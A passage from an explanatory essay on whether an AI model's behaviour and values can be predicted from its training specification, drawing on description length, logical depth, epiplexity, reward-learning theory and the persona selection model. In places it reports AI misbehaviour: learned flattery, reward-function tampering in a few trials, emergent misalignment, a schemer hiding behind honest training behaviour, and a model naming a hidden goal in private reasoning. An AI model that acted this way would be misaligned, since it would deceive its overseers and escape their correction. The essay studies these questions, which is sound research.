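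They concede that the argument does not apply to probabilistic prediction. People often predict their own choices without deliberating, for instance that they will not have ice cream for dinner, and are usually right. Against probabilistic methods, they cite a theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. They infer that whatever controls an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI and would need predicting just as much. But a regulator needs to model only what it regulates, as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without tracking the molecules of air. Their stronger objection is that a probabilistic forecast of an AI's safety should come with a proven margin of error, and they know of no reliable method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

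## How short a description of the training environment can be

The theorems about computation don't establish how much a predictor would have to know about a particular system. Before training, the predictor has only the specification. If it were a few pages long, a person could at least read all of it and hope to reason from it.

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x exactly and then halts. A million digits of π have a short description because a small program can calculate them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on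 x. The conditional description length, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

### The bound for a training run

Running a program on some data cannot increase the description length by more than the length of the program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this rule as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where f is the program, x its input and c a constant. Training is a program that takes the data and the seed as input, so

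K(parameters) ≤ length of the code + K(data) + length of the seed + c.

A single program can contain the training code, the seed and the shortest description of the data, and use them to reconstruct the data, carry out the run and print the final parameters. The shortest program that prints those parameters therefore cannot be longer than this one. This requires the run to be reproducible to the last digit, which ordinary hardware does not always ensure.

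According to Simon and colleagues, modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and are trained on trillions of tokens. The sizes below are assumed round numbers of roughly that order and do not describe any actual model.

| Part | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data, uncompressed | 15 trillion tokens at 17 bits each | 32 terabytes |
| Data, compressed | 2.5 bits per token | 4.7 terabytes |
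| Finished parameters | 1 trillion at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes |
| Training code | | 10 megabytes |
| Seed | 64 bits | 8 bytes |

The code is about one part in 470,000 of the compressed data, so the data account for almost all of the description's length. For a model of this size, the bound is 4.7 terabytes, while copying out the parameters takes only 2. The bound is therefore informative only for someone who already has the data. That person is missing only the code and the seed, so K(parameters | data) is at most about ten megabytes.

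Compressing text to 2.5 bits per token requires a good language model, and a fair count would have to include that model's size. Finzi and colleagues describe a method called prequential coding that avoids having to add it. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, with fewer bits for likelier tokens, and both then train on that piece before moving to the next. At the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and a copy of the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses along the way, so if the loss averaged 2.5 bits per token over the run, 4.7 terabytes would be enough to describe both the data and the parameters.

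### Understanding a network through its recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can work out from them how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that we understand such a network best through its architecture, learning rule and objective, and a pointer to its training data. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, study how brains learn before trying to read what brains have learned.

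They think the weights are hard to summarise because the world is hard to summarise. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them and that there is a famous song about red ones, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, by following three rules, but nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go.

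This is plausible, but it can't be proved for any particular dataset. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Chaitin that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any specific string's shortest description is longer than that limit. So although nearly all strings the size of a training set have no short description, nobody can prove that no program of a few pages would generate a given training set.

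Lillicrap and Kording also claim that knowing the recipe allows useful "interventions and predictions", but they report no test of this. Simon and colleagues review some results that can serve as tests. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and halves the number of steps, the run follows nearly the same path. Image generators with quite different architectures, trained on the same pictures, produce nearly identical images from the same random starting noise. For networks whose weights barely move during training, theorists can accurately predict the average error on new data if they also know the structure of the inputs.

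Knowing the recipe lets us predict how a run will respond to a change of settings, or how well the network will do, but these predictions don't cover what a network will have learned about balloons. The result on image generators even suggests that the choice of architecture can make rather little difference to the outcome. If two teams used the same 100 lines of code to train networks, one on animal photographs and the other on X-rays, studying the code would not reveal which network could recognise a fracture.

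Researchers also disagree about whether there is a level of description between the recipe and the full list of weights. Simon and colleagues hope to find aggregate quantities like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording say the analogy with gases may be misleading for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They argue that no compact model can do what a brain does in domains where the environment has no compact description.

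The argument is sound for a model that has to do the task, since a model that recognises balloons must contain the facts about balloons. But someone predicting a model's behaviour often needs much less than a working copy of it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions. An observer can learn the network's dynamics from its spontaneous activity, without measuring every connection. The same paper notes that researchers know all of an artificial network's connections, its training rule and every training stimulus, and still have to ask what the smallest sufficient set of measurements would be. The answer depends on how detailed the prediction has to be.

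### Short descriptions that take long to use

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* expresses doubt that Kolmogorov complexity is suited to explaining why training is hard to understand. One good reason for doubt is that K ignores computing time. By a common estimate, which Finzi and colleagues use, training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or 9 × 10^25 for the model in the table. Someone with the data and the ten megabytes of code has a complete description of the parameters, but has to do all that arithmetic to find the value of any of them.

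In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that also takes computing time into account. An object is deep if it contains evidence that a long computation produced it. A string of coin tosses is shallow because a program can store the string and print it. A string of zeros is also shallow because a tiny program produces it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the known short programs for producing them are slow, but nobody has proved that no fast short program exists.

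A program can always print an object quickly by listing it in full, so the exact definition of depth has to account for such programs. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. This means that every quick way of producing the object includes at least s bits of unexplained detail. An object y can also be deep relative to another object x, if all the near-shortest programs that compute y from x run slowly.

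A training run's parameters are deep relative to the data if every program close in length to the shortest one that computes them from the data is slow. Predicting deep parameters quickly therefore takes a much longer program. A program that lists all two terabytes of parameters is fast, for example, but it is far longer than the ten megabytes of code that would produce them from the data. The parameters of most large runs seem likely to be deep, but nobody has proved it. Bennett notes that proving a deep object deep takes exponential effort, and that a shallow object can never be proved shallow.

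The 2012 essay also gives a thought experiment showing that K alone is of little use for prediction. Suppose a deterministic generator of random-looking numbers had decided every chance event in the history of the Earth. Every complex object in that world, including every text, would then have a very short description but about the same depth as in ours. A small program could generate a language model's training data, but the model would be no easier to predict.

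### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues build the observer's limits into the definition. Fix a time limit T, and consider all programs P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within that time. Let P* be the program that makes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the random data, and the expected value E[log 1/P(X)], with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, a measure of the structure that an observer with time T can extract. The other term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which counts whatever looks random to that observer.

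Pseudorandom numbers are an example of how this differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program and a seed produce them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. But an observer without the seed cannot distinguish them from coin tosses in a feasible amount of computing time. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming secure generators exist, that the time-bounded entropy of such numbers is almost as large as their length, and that their epiplexity is close to a small constant.

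Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the estimates come from neural networks. Prequential coding gives a rough estimate. It takes the number of bits needed to send the data and the network together, and subtracts the number needed to send the data to a receiver who already has the finished network. The difference is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss in the table's example averages 2.5 bits per token over the run and ends at 2.4, the difference over 15 trillion tokens is about 190 gigabytes, or 1.5 bits per parameter instead of the 16 that each one occupies. This figure is not a strict upper limit, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and only the information that separates student from teacher counts.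 This method usually gives estimates several times smaller.

Several of their experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language-model networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The three rules compared are about equally short. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the network learned almost at once. On rule 30 the network made no progress, and the output contained only entropy, with no structure. On rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The length of an environment's rules is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it.

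A further experiment on rule 54 compared a network that predicted the final state directly with one that worked through the intermediate states. With little computing power, the direct predictor did better. It probably relied on regularities such as patterns that travel along the row and collide in predictable ways, and its epiplexity grew with computing power. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, apparently because it had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply. The rule is a sufficient description for an observer with enough computing power to run it, but other observers need a longer one.

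The same trade-off probably applies to predicting the result of a training run with less compute than the run uses. The code and the data would then be the wrong description to work from, and the right one might be a large body of regularities about what networks learn from what data. This is an extrapolation, because the networks in the experiment predicted the states of an automaton, not the results of training.

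A predictor also can't assume that a network will contain only what went into generating its data. Finzi and colleagues gave networks sequences of eight symbols, along with part of the table of probabilities that had produced each sequence. The generating program has the whole table and draws each next symbol from it. The networks learned to use the part they could see and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, a method the generating program doesn't contain.

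A description of the training environment also needs to include the order of the data, because order can affect what a network learns. In one experiment, networks were trained on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. The networks that saw the position first had a higher loss but learned more structure. After fine-tuning, they did as well as the other networks on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

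In tests on natural data with networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Structure was a tiny part of the information in every case, and over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail such as exact pixel values. This is encouraging for coarse predictions, because most of the data may not matter to them. However, the amount of structure is not fixed. Finzi and colleagues assume that the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as the number of training tokens to the power −β. They derive that, with unlimited computing power, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens grows as D^(1−β). If β is 0.3, for example, doubling the data multiplies the structure by about 1.6. Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, so training on two datasets with the same epiplexity could produce opposite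 habits.

### Whether natural data reduce to a few statistics

If the structure in natural data followed a few known laws, a predictor could work from those laws instead of the data. Simon and colleagues point out that some shared structure must exist, because a theorem shows that no single learning method generalises well on completely arbitrary data. Several regularities are well established. Word frequencies follow a power law (Zipf's law) in a wide range of languages, so a few words are very common and most are rare. Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, meaning that the strength of variation falls off as a fixed power of its frequency, so coarse features dominate fine ones. Text and images are also hierarchical. In text, for example, words form phrases and phrases form sentences.

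A handful of such statistics is enough for some purposes. Predictions of average error for networks whose weights barely change during training use no information about the inputs beyond their statistical structure. Simon and colleagues write that in many cases models appear to get their learning signal from a small set of statistics.

They do not claim to know which statistics these are. They write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", and their list of open problems includes what a theory that could capture natural data would look like. They say the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of deep learning, in reply to critics who say it needs the theory of data more.

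The known regularities are too coarse to determine what a model will do. If all the words in a library were shuffled at random, Zipf's law would hold exactly as well as before, but a model trained on the result would never produce a sentence. If every story in which a liar suffers were rewritten so that the liar prospers, the word frequencies and grammatical hierarchy would hardly change, but a model trained on the stories would learn something different about lying. Statistics that predict a model's average loss can therefore fail to determine its dispositions. Whether its values have a short description of their own is a separate question.

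### Environments that are not files

The bound on K(parameters) assumes that the data exist before the run. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the data are generated during the run, but the environment still has a short description. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, used no human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm, both brief, generated all of its training data. Its opponent needed no extra description because it was the same program. The trained network still takes up megabytes, which makes it a good candidate for an object that is simple in Kolmogorov's sense and deep in Bennett's.

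An agent that learns by searching the live web, talking with people or bargaining with other companies' agents is in a different position. No file contains the people or the web. The developer can only record what they send back, and the bound becomes

K(parameters) ≤ length of the code + K(log) + length of the seed + c,

where the log lists every reply from outside in the order in which it arrived. It need not include the model's own actions, since the code and the seed regenerate them. Such a log can be fairly small. A million episodes with 10,000 tokens of replies in each would come to about 21 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the uncompressed pretraining data in the table.

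But the log exists only once the run is over, and it does not help to predict any other run. If the seed or the learning rate changes, the model will sooner or later send a message that it did not send before, and the log will not contain the reply. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* treats the parameters as the state of a dynamical system and the training data as its surroundings. The surroundings do not change when the model learns from a fixed dataset, but a live environment responds to the model, so predicting the run beforehand requires a theory of how the environment responds.

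Developers can avoid part of the problem by replacing human raters or the live web with something that can be stored as a file. They often train a separate network, called a reward model, to imitate the raters and provide the scores for the main run. They can also give the agent a stored copy of the web. Either substitute makes the run reproducible and lets a predictor study the environment in advance. But the prediction then holds for a model trained on the substitute, and a model trained with real people may turn out differently wherever the imitation is poor.

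### What remains to describe once a pretrained model is given

Few developers start from nothing. Most take a pretrained model and train it further, and for them the relevant quantity is the conditional description length of the new parameters, given the old ones:

K(new parameters | old parameters) ≤ length of the code + K(new data | old parameters) + length of the seed + c.

If the fine-tuning data consist of 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, they take 1.6 megabytes at 2.5 bits per token, and probably less, because the pretrained model can be used to compress them. Fine-tuning may change all trillion parameters, and a list of the new values would again fill two terabytes. But given the pretrained model, a couple of megabytes of data and code are enough to reproduce them. This takes 3 × 10^19 operations, a three-millionth of the original run. In his essay, Bennett calls an object wise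 if it is deep and a large and interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. A pretrained model seems to fit this description well, since many fine-tuned versions can be quickly derived from it.

How much remains to be learned also depends on what the learner has already received. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a deterministic simulator of financial crises. A risk model that sees only the simulated market histories can learn by discovering their regularities. If it also receives the simulator's code, the structural information left for it to learn from the histories can drop sharply. The experiment on rule 54 suggests that this happens only if the model has enough computing power to run the code.

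A short addition to the description can produce a large change in behaviour. For example, reversing one sign in a chess engine's scoring formula makes a program that played to win play to lose. The change takes only a few bits to describe, but its effect depends entirely on the engine. Similarly, a person could read a small set of fine-tuning examples and still not foresee how they will change a model whose existing dispositions are unknown.

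The effect of fine-tuning may be somewhat easier to calculate. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the parameters, so the effects of many small weight changes approximately add up. If a model is exactly linear in its parameters, the objective is squared error and the steps are small, theorists can calculate the result of training without following each update. This calculation uses the pretrained network's gradients, and computing those requires all of its parameters, so the megabytes that describe the fine-tuning are useful only together with the terabytes that describe the pretrained network.

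## Whether the training environment settles the values

A complete training specification determines a model's values, along with everything else about it, but nobody can work out the values from the specification. Developers would settle for inferring, from the behaviour they know training rewarded, what the finished model will favour in situations that training never covered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI's values cannot be inferred from its training environment. An online supplement to the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the barn's owner, and most likely it has a mixture of many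 such preferences. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn red during training, but they would lead to quite different behaviour in a more capable AI that could choose its own activities.

The argument claims that neither the training data nor anything else we know about training settles the values. The claim about the data is hard to dispute, because a system's responses to some inputs do not logically constrain its responses to others. Developers can narrow the possibilities by adding situations in which the candidate values would lead to different behaviour, for instance by leaving the painter unobserved or asking for a grey barn. But they cannot stage every situation that matters, such as one in which the AI really could take control of its own inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's present friendliness is an equilibrium among many internal forces, which may shift when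 the model becomes more intelligent or starts to change its surroundings.

The claim that nothing else settles the values needs more support, and much of what they offer comes from evolution.

### What evolution suggests

Another of the book's supplements, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels as its first example. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection produced an urge to hide nuts. Storing food as part of a plan to pass on their genes would have required concepts like winter and mating, and the squirrels' ancestors had to survive long before any of them could have formed these concepts. The human taste for sugar arose similarly. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious in the ancestral environment, and evolution could more easily link taste buds to an existing reward system than build in a concept of nutrition. Now that people can manufacture sweets, the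 same taste leads them to eat badly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, too, to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour during training, and they suspect that chatbots have acquired a drive to flatter in this way.

People also did not come to value reproduction itself. Sperm and egg banks offer the chance of hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone seeks it. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, and 48.9 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the correct figure is about 43,000, which strengthens their case. They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since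 the sample was not representative and some respondents may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer.

These examples are good evidence that drives produced by selection stop serving their original purpose when conditions change, but much weaker evidence that the drives are unpredictable. Nearly everyone likes sugar, and a biologist who knew which nutrients were scarce and which of them a tongue can detect might have guessed that, though the love of music would have been harder to guess. Flattery is also weak evidence of unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models are learning to win approval rather than do people good "just as theory has predicted for decades", in which case this part of the outcome was predictable.

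They also describe the training data as equally consistent with "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". That is true only where the raters judge correctly. Where raters approve of bad but flattering advice, the data fit the second value better, even though it is the wrong one. Someone who studied the raters' mistakes could foresee this.

The squirrel's instinct is also crude because the urge had to come before the concepts. In a language model the order is largely reversed, since pretraining has already taught it a good deal about what help is by the time developers reward it for being helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that ambiguous data would remain a problem even if training produced only systems that pursue long-term goals coherently.

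### Breeding instead of natural selection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape training, whereas nobody chose the traits that natural selection favoured. He thinks people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the friendliest and most intelligent of them ran the breeding programme carefully, he suggests, it might not break down until it had produced people far more capable than humans are today.

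Defenders of the book reply that selection controls only the traits it acts on. A tiger's orange coat hides it from deer, which can hardly tell orange from green, but stands out to any animal that can. Raters may likewise miss some features of a model. Even deliberate breeding has side effects, such as the breathing problems of pugs. Dog breeders also start with an animal whose traits are familiar and vary within known limits, whereas a neural network could turn out in many more ways.

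Breeding pugs had side effects, but experience makes such effects predictable. Anyone who breeds for flat faces today knows what to expect. Training also gives developers much finer control than breeding does, because they can specify the desired response to billions of inputs, while a breeder can only choose which animals mate. The remark about dogs seems to me the strongest part of the defence. How convincing it is depends on whether the network that emerges from pretraining is a familiar kind of thing, and some researchers think it is.

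### The reply from inductive bias

The number of solutions that fit the data is little help in predicting which one training will find. Suppose a network has learned to distinguish cats from dogs using 10,000 photographs, and we show it 1,000 new ones. There are 2^1000 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with the training data. If training were equally likely to produce any of these labellings, the network would get about half of the new photographs right. Real classifiers do far better, so training must favour some solutions over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A popular explanation is that many different parameter settings compute the same simple function, which makes gradient descent more likely to find one of those settings.

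Let P(v) be the probability that training would arrive at the values v if the data did not favour any values over others. For two sets of values that fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(v₁ | data) / P(v₂ | data) = P(v₁) / P(v₂).

If two sets of values fit the training data equally well, the data cancel out and their relative probability depends only on the bias. If each additional bit of description halves P(v), values with a description ten bits shorter are 1,024 times as likely. The data and the bias together may therefore determine the values even when the data alone do not.

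To predict values from a bias towards simple functions, one has to know the bias precisely enough to say which values it favours. Knowing that training prefers simple functions does not tell us whether being helpful is simpler than winning approval. The choice of programming language hardly affects the description length of terabytes of parameters, but it can easily change which of two values has the shorter description when they differ by ten bits. For a pretrained network, the relevant language presumably consists of the concepts it has already learned, which researchers can only partly identify. The simplest values that fit the training might also be bad ones.

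Mathematicians express knowledge of this kind as generalisation bounds, which are proven limits on how much worse a learner will do on new cases than on its training cases. Nobody has bounds that would let us deduce a large model's values, but this reflects the present state of mathematics, not a property of the training algorithm. If we could prove that an algorithm followed a particular version of Occam's razor, we could prove some things about its predictions. For example, after it had trained on a million presses of a switch, each of which lit a lamp, it would not confidently predict that the next press would fail. However, standard bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, so even a very good bound would not cover the unfamiliar situations that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

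Nobody can currently derive a model's values from its training data. This does not mean that the values will always be unpredictable in practice, or that they vary haphazardly from one training run to the next.

### What reward does to a network

One way to make the bias more specific is to look at what the learning rule does with a reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for neural networks, the update after an action is

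θ(t+1) = θ(t) + r R ∇ log p(action | situation),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and R is the reward. The gradient points towards parameters that make the action more probable, and the reward determines how far to move. A negative reward makes the action less probable. Nothing in the rule requires the network to represent the reward, let alone to want it.

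Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training does not by default produce "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the active computations are mostly ones for recognising rubbish and picking it up, so the update strengthens these. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. But training has not reinforced thinking about the button, and if the robot pressed the button itself, it might stop caring about rubbish. Turner therefore expects it to leave the button alone.

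Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the only red object, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Turner is using the barn argument against one confident prediction about what AI systems will want. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about replacing that prediction with a better one. He thinks a predictor should ask what the network was computing when the rewards came.

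The essay covers only some learning algorithms, mainly those that adjust a network's choices directly without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, notes that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Turner has since given up one of his arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would learn about reward too late for thoughts of reward to become its main motive. But a language model already knows about reward from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the start. Pretraining also supplies the concept of helping people. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He cites an older Anthropic experiment in which a model tampered with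 its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also concedes that researchers have no reliable test for other forms of the motive, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. For example, a model that writes about wanting a high reward may only mean that it wants to do well.

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed this view into a general account of values in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the theory holds that reinforcement creates human values, which are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Enough such events produce a disposition to value friendship that is active only in some circumstances.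 If AI systems form values in the same way, a list of a model's values would be of little use for predicting its behaviour without the contexts that activate them.

### How far the comparison with the genome carries

Turner also argues from genetics in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Each brain learns its own concepts, so the genome cannot specify where in the brain a concept such as family will end up. It therefore cannot encode a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about one's family. It can encode a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Turner infers that human values must come from fairly simple inborn circuits together with learning. Yet most people end up caring about others, so if he is right, a specification that contains none of our values produces fairly regular ones.

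The obstacle is less the genome's size than its lack of a way to refer to values. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes, which is enough space for a long list of values. Turner has become less sure that the genome has no way to refer to them. He first put the chance of some workaround below 4 per cent, then moved to 8 and later 3 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent, after researchers found a training technique, gradient routing, that seems to give rough control over which parts of a network learn what.

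*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to argue against shard theory. If values are partly heritable, genes must make a difference to them. But heritability concerns differences between people, and a gene could change someone's values by making a simple circuit more or less sensitive, without encoding any value. A commenter on the critique also points out that inborn rewards change with development, as when sex drive rises at puberty. A specification of a human being therefore includes when the rewards change as well as what they are.

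The comparison gives only limited support to the idea that an AI's behaviour can be predicted. The genome is only part of what produces a person's values. Parents, language and society supply the rest, and none of these has a short description. The regularity of human values also shows only that similar specifications lead to similar results, not that anyone could have worked out the results from the specification. We know what people value because we have met many of them, and we have no such record for a new kind of AI system.

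### A constitution as a short specification

A pretrained language model has learned many concepts together with their names, so its developers, unlike the genome, can refer to honesty or cruelty by writing the word.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives the constitution's length as over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

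A constitution affects behaviour in many situations, but specifying it to someone who already has the pretrained model takes very few bits. At 2.5 bits per token, a 35,000-token constitution has a conditional description length of about 11 kilobytes. If the pretrained model itself writes the synthetic examples, the constitution, the code and the seed are enough to reproduce those examples exactly, however many there are. Real training also uses other data, such as programming tasks, which add to the total.

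The constitution states the values Anthropic intends the model to have, which may differ from the values it ends up with. Willison recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of the text before it was published, so training had stored it in the parameters, but a model can recite a text without acting on it. The document also deliberately leaves much to interpretation. Azar describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude had struggled to apply the older guidelines, published in 2023, to new situations. Principles cover many more cases than rules, but they don't allow the same definite predictions, because we also have to know how the model will interpret them, and this depends on what it learned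 in pretraining.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), presents a hypothesis that would explain why such a short specification might work. It proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires modelling the people in it. Under this hypothesis, later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. Anthropic's shorter statement of the idea, also titled *The persona selection model*, calls the Assistant "pure roleplay" before this later training and says the basic picture remains true afterwards.

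In its strictest form, the hypothesis treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conscientious programmer is initially 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that each example of sabotaged code is three times as likely to come from the malicious one. After seven examples the odds are 2,187 to 1,000 in favour of the malicious programmer, and the model should then behave maliciously in other matters too. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Values would also take very little information to specify. Picking one character out of a million takes only 20 bits, although refining that character takes more. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this view somewhat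 too strong for the evidence.

Their hypothesis also includes a fairly specific inductive bias. They argue that gradient descent tends to reuse existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers, and that a simulated person is a convenient mechanism to reuse for an assistant. If so, developers are more like dog breeders than the defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares think, because the developers start from familiar kinds of characters.

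Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors", as a human writer would.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one contradicted itself twice about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the limited abilities of the underlying network, like an author who writes a character badly. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour counts in favour of the hypothesis and strange behaviour counts as a malfunction, very little can count against it. In a more informative experiment, a model had to continue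 the words of a user who was tossing a coin to decide whether to give the model a task it likes or a harmful one it dislikes. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned a probability of 88 per cent to the result that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other. Its pretrained version typically put the chances near even. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected the text written for the user, which is odd if the network is just a neutral simulator.

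Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. They describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, although no single character has that aim. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character, particularly on tasks unlike anything people do. It seems to them that the hypothesis did not become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, which predicts that heavy reinforcement learning will distort the existing character instead of selecting a different one.

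On this view, too, training does not fully determine the model's values. An honest assistant and a schemer who always acts like one can give the same answers throughout training. Which of them the model ends up simulating depends on how probable each was to begin with, which in turn depends on the pretraining text.

### What each view predicts

The views are partly compatible, but experiments can distinguish them. The predictions below follow from the arguments above, though the views' proponents have not endorsed all of these predictions in this form.

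| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and present knowledge leave values open | Models that behave alike in training come apart in unfamiliar situations | Separately trained models keep behaving alike, and as intended, in unfamiliar situations |
| Inductive bias settles values | Separate runs on ambiguous data settle on the same value, and a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand identifies it | Runs settle on different values, or no such measure works |
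| Reward reinforces habits | Models pursue what they were doing when rewards arrived, mostly in similar contexts | Ordinary training produces models that reliably prefer reward to completing the task |
| Training selects a character | Narrow training changes traits that go together in people and fictional characters | Traits change in combinations that no plausible character has |

Turner would consider his prediction wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that tried to influence its own reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse contexts and without instructions to do so.

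Repeating a training run is a good test of how haphazard the resulting values are. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if developers trained it twice. Similar values across runs would count against this suggestion but would not refute their main worry, because every run might produce an AI that tries to win approval instead of helping. Experimenters therefore also need to check which values the runs produce.

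Researchers could distinguish character selection from a general preference for simplicity by keeping the fine-tuning data fixed and changing the pretraining text. Suppose one model is pretrained on text in which people who use a certain phrase are mostly honest, and another on text in which they are mostly dishonest. Both models are then fine-tuned to use the phrase. If fine-tuning selects characters, the first model should become more honest and the second less honest. If the bias depends only on the architecture and the learning rule, changing the pretraining text should make no difference.

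## Predicting behaviour from the parameters

Running a trained network once gives its response to one input, but most questions about behaviour concern far more inputs than anyone could run. For example, a developer might ask how often a coding agent would delete files that its users want to keep. The parameters and the distribution of requests together determine this rate, but the developer still has to work it out.

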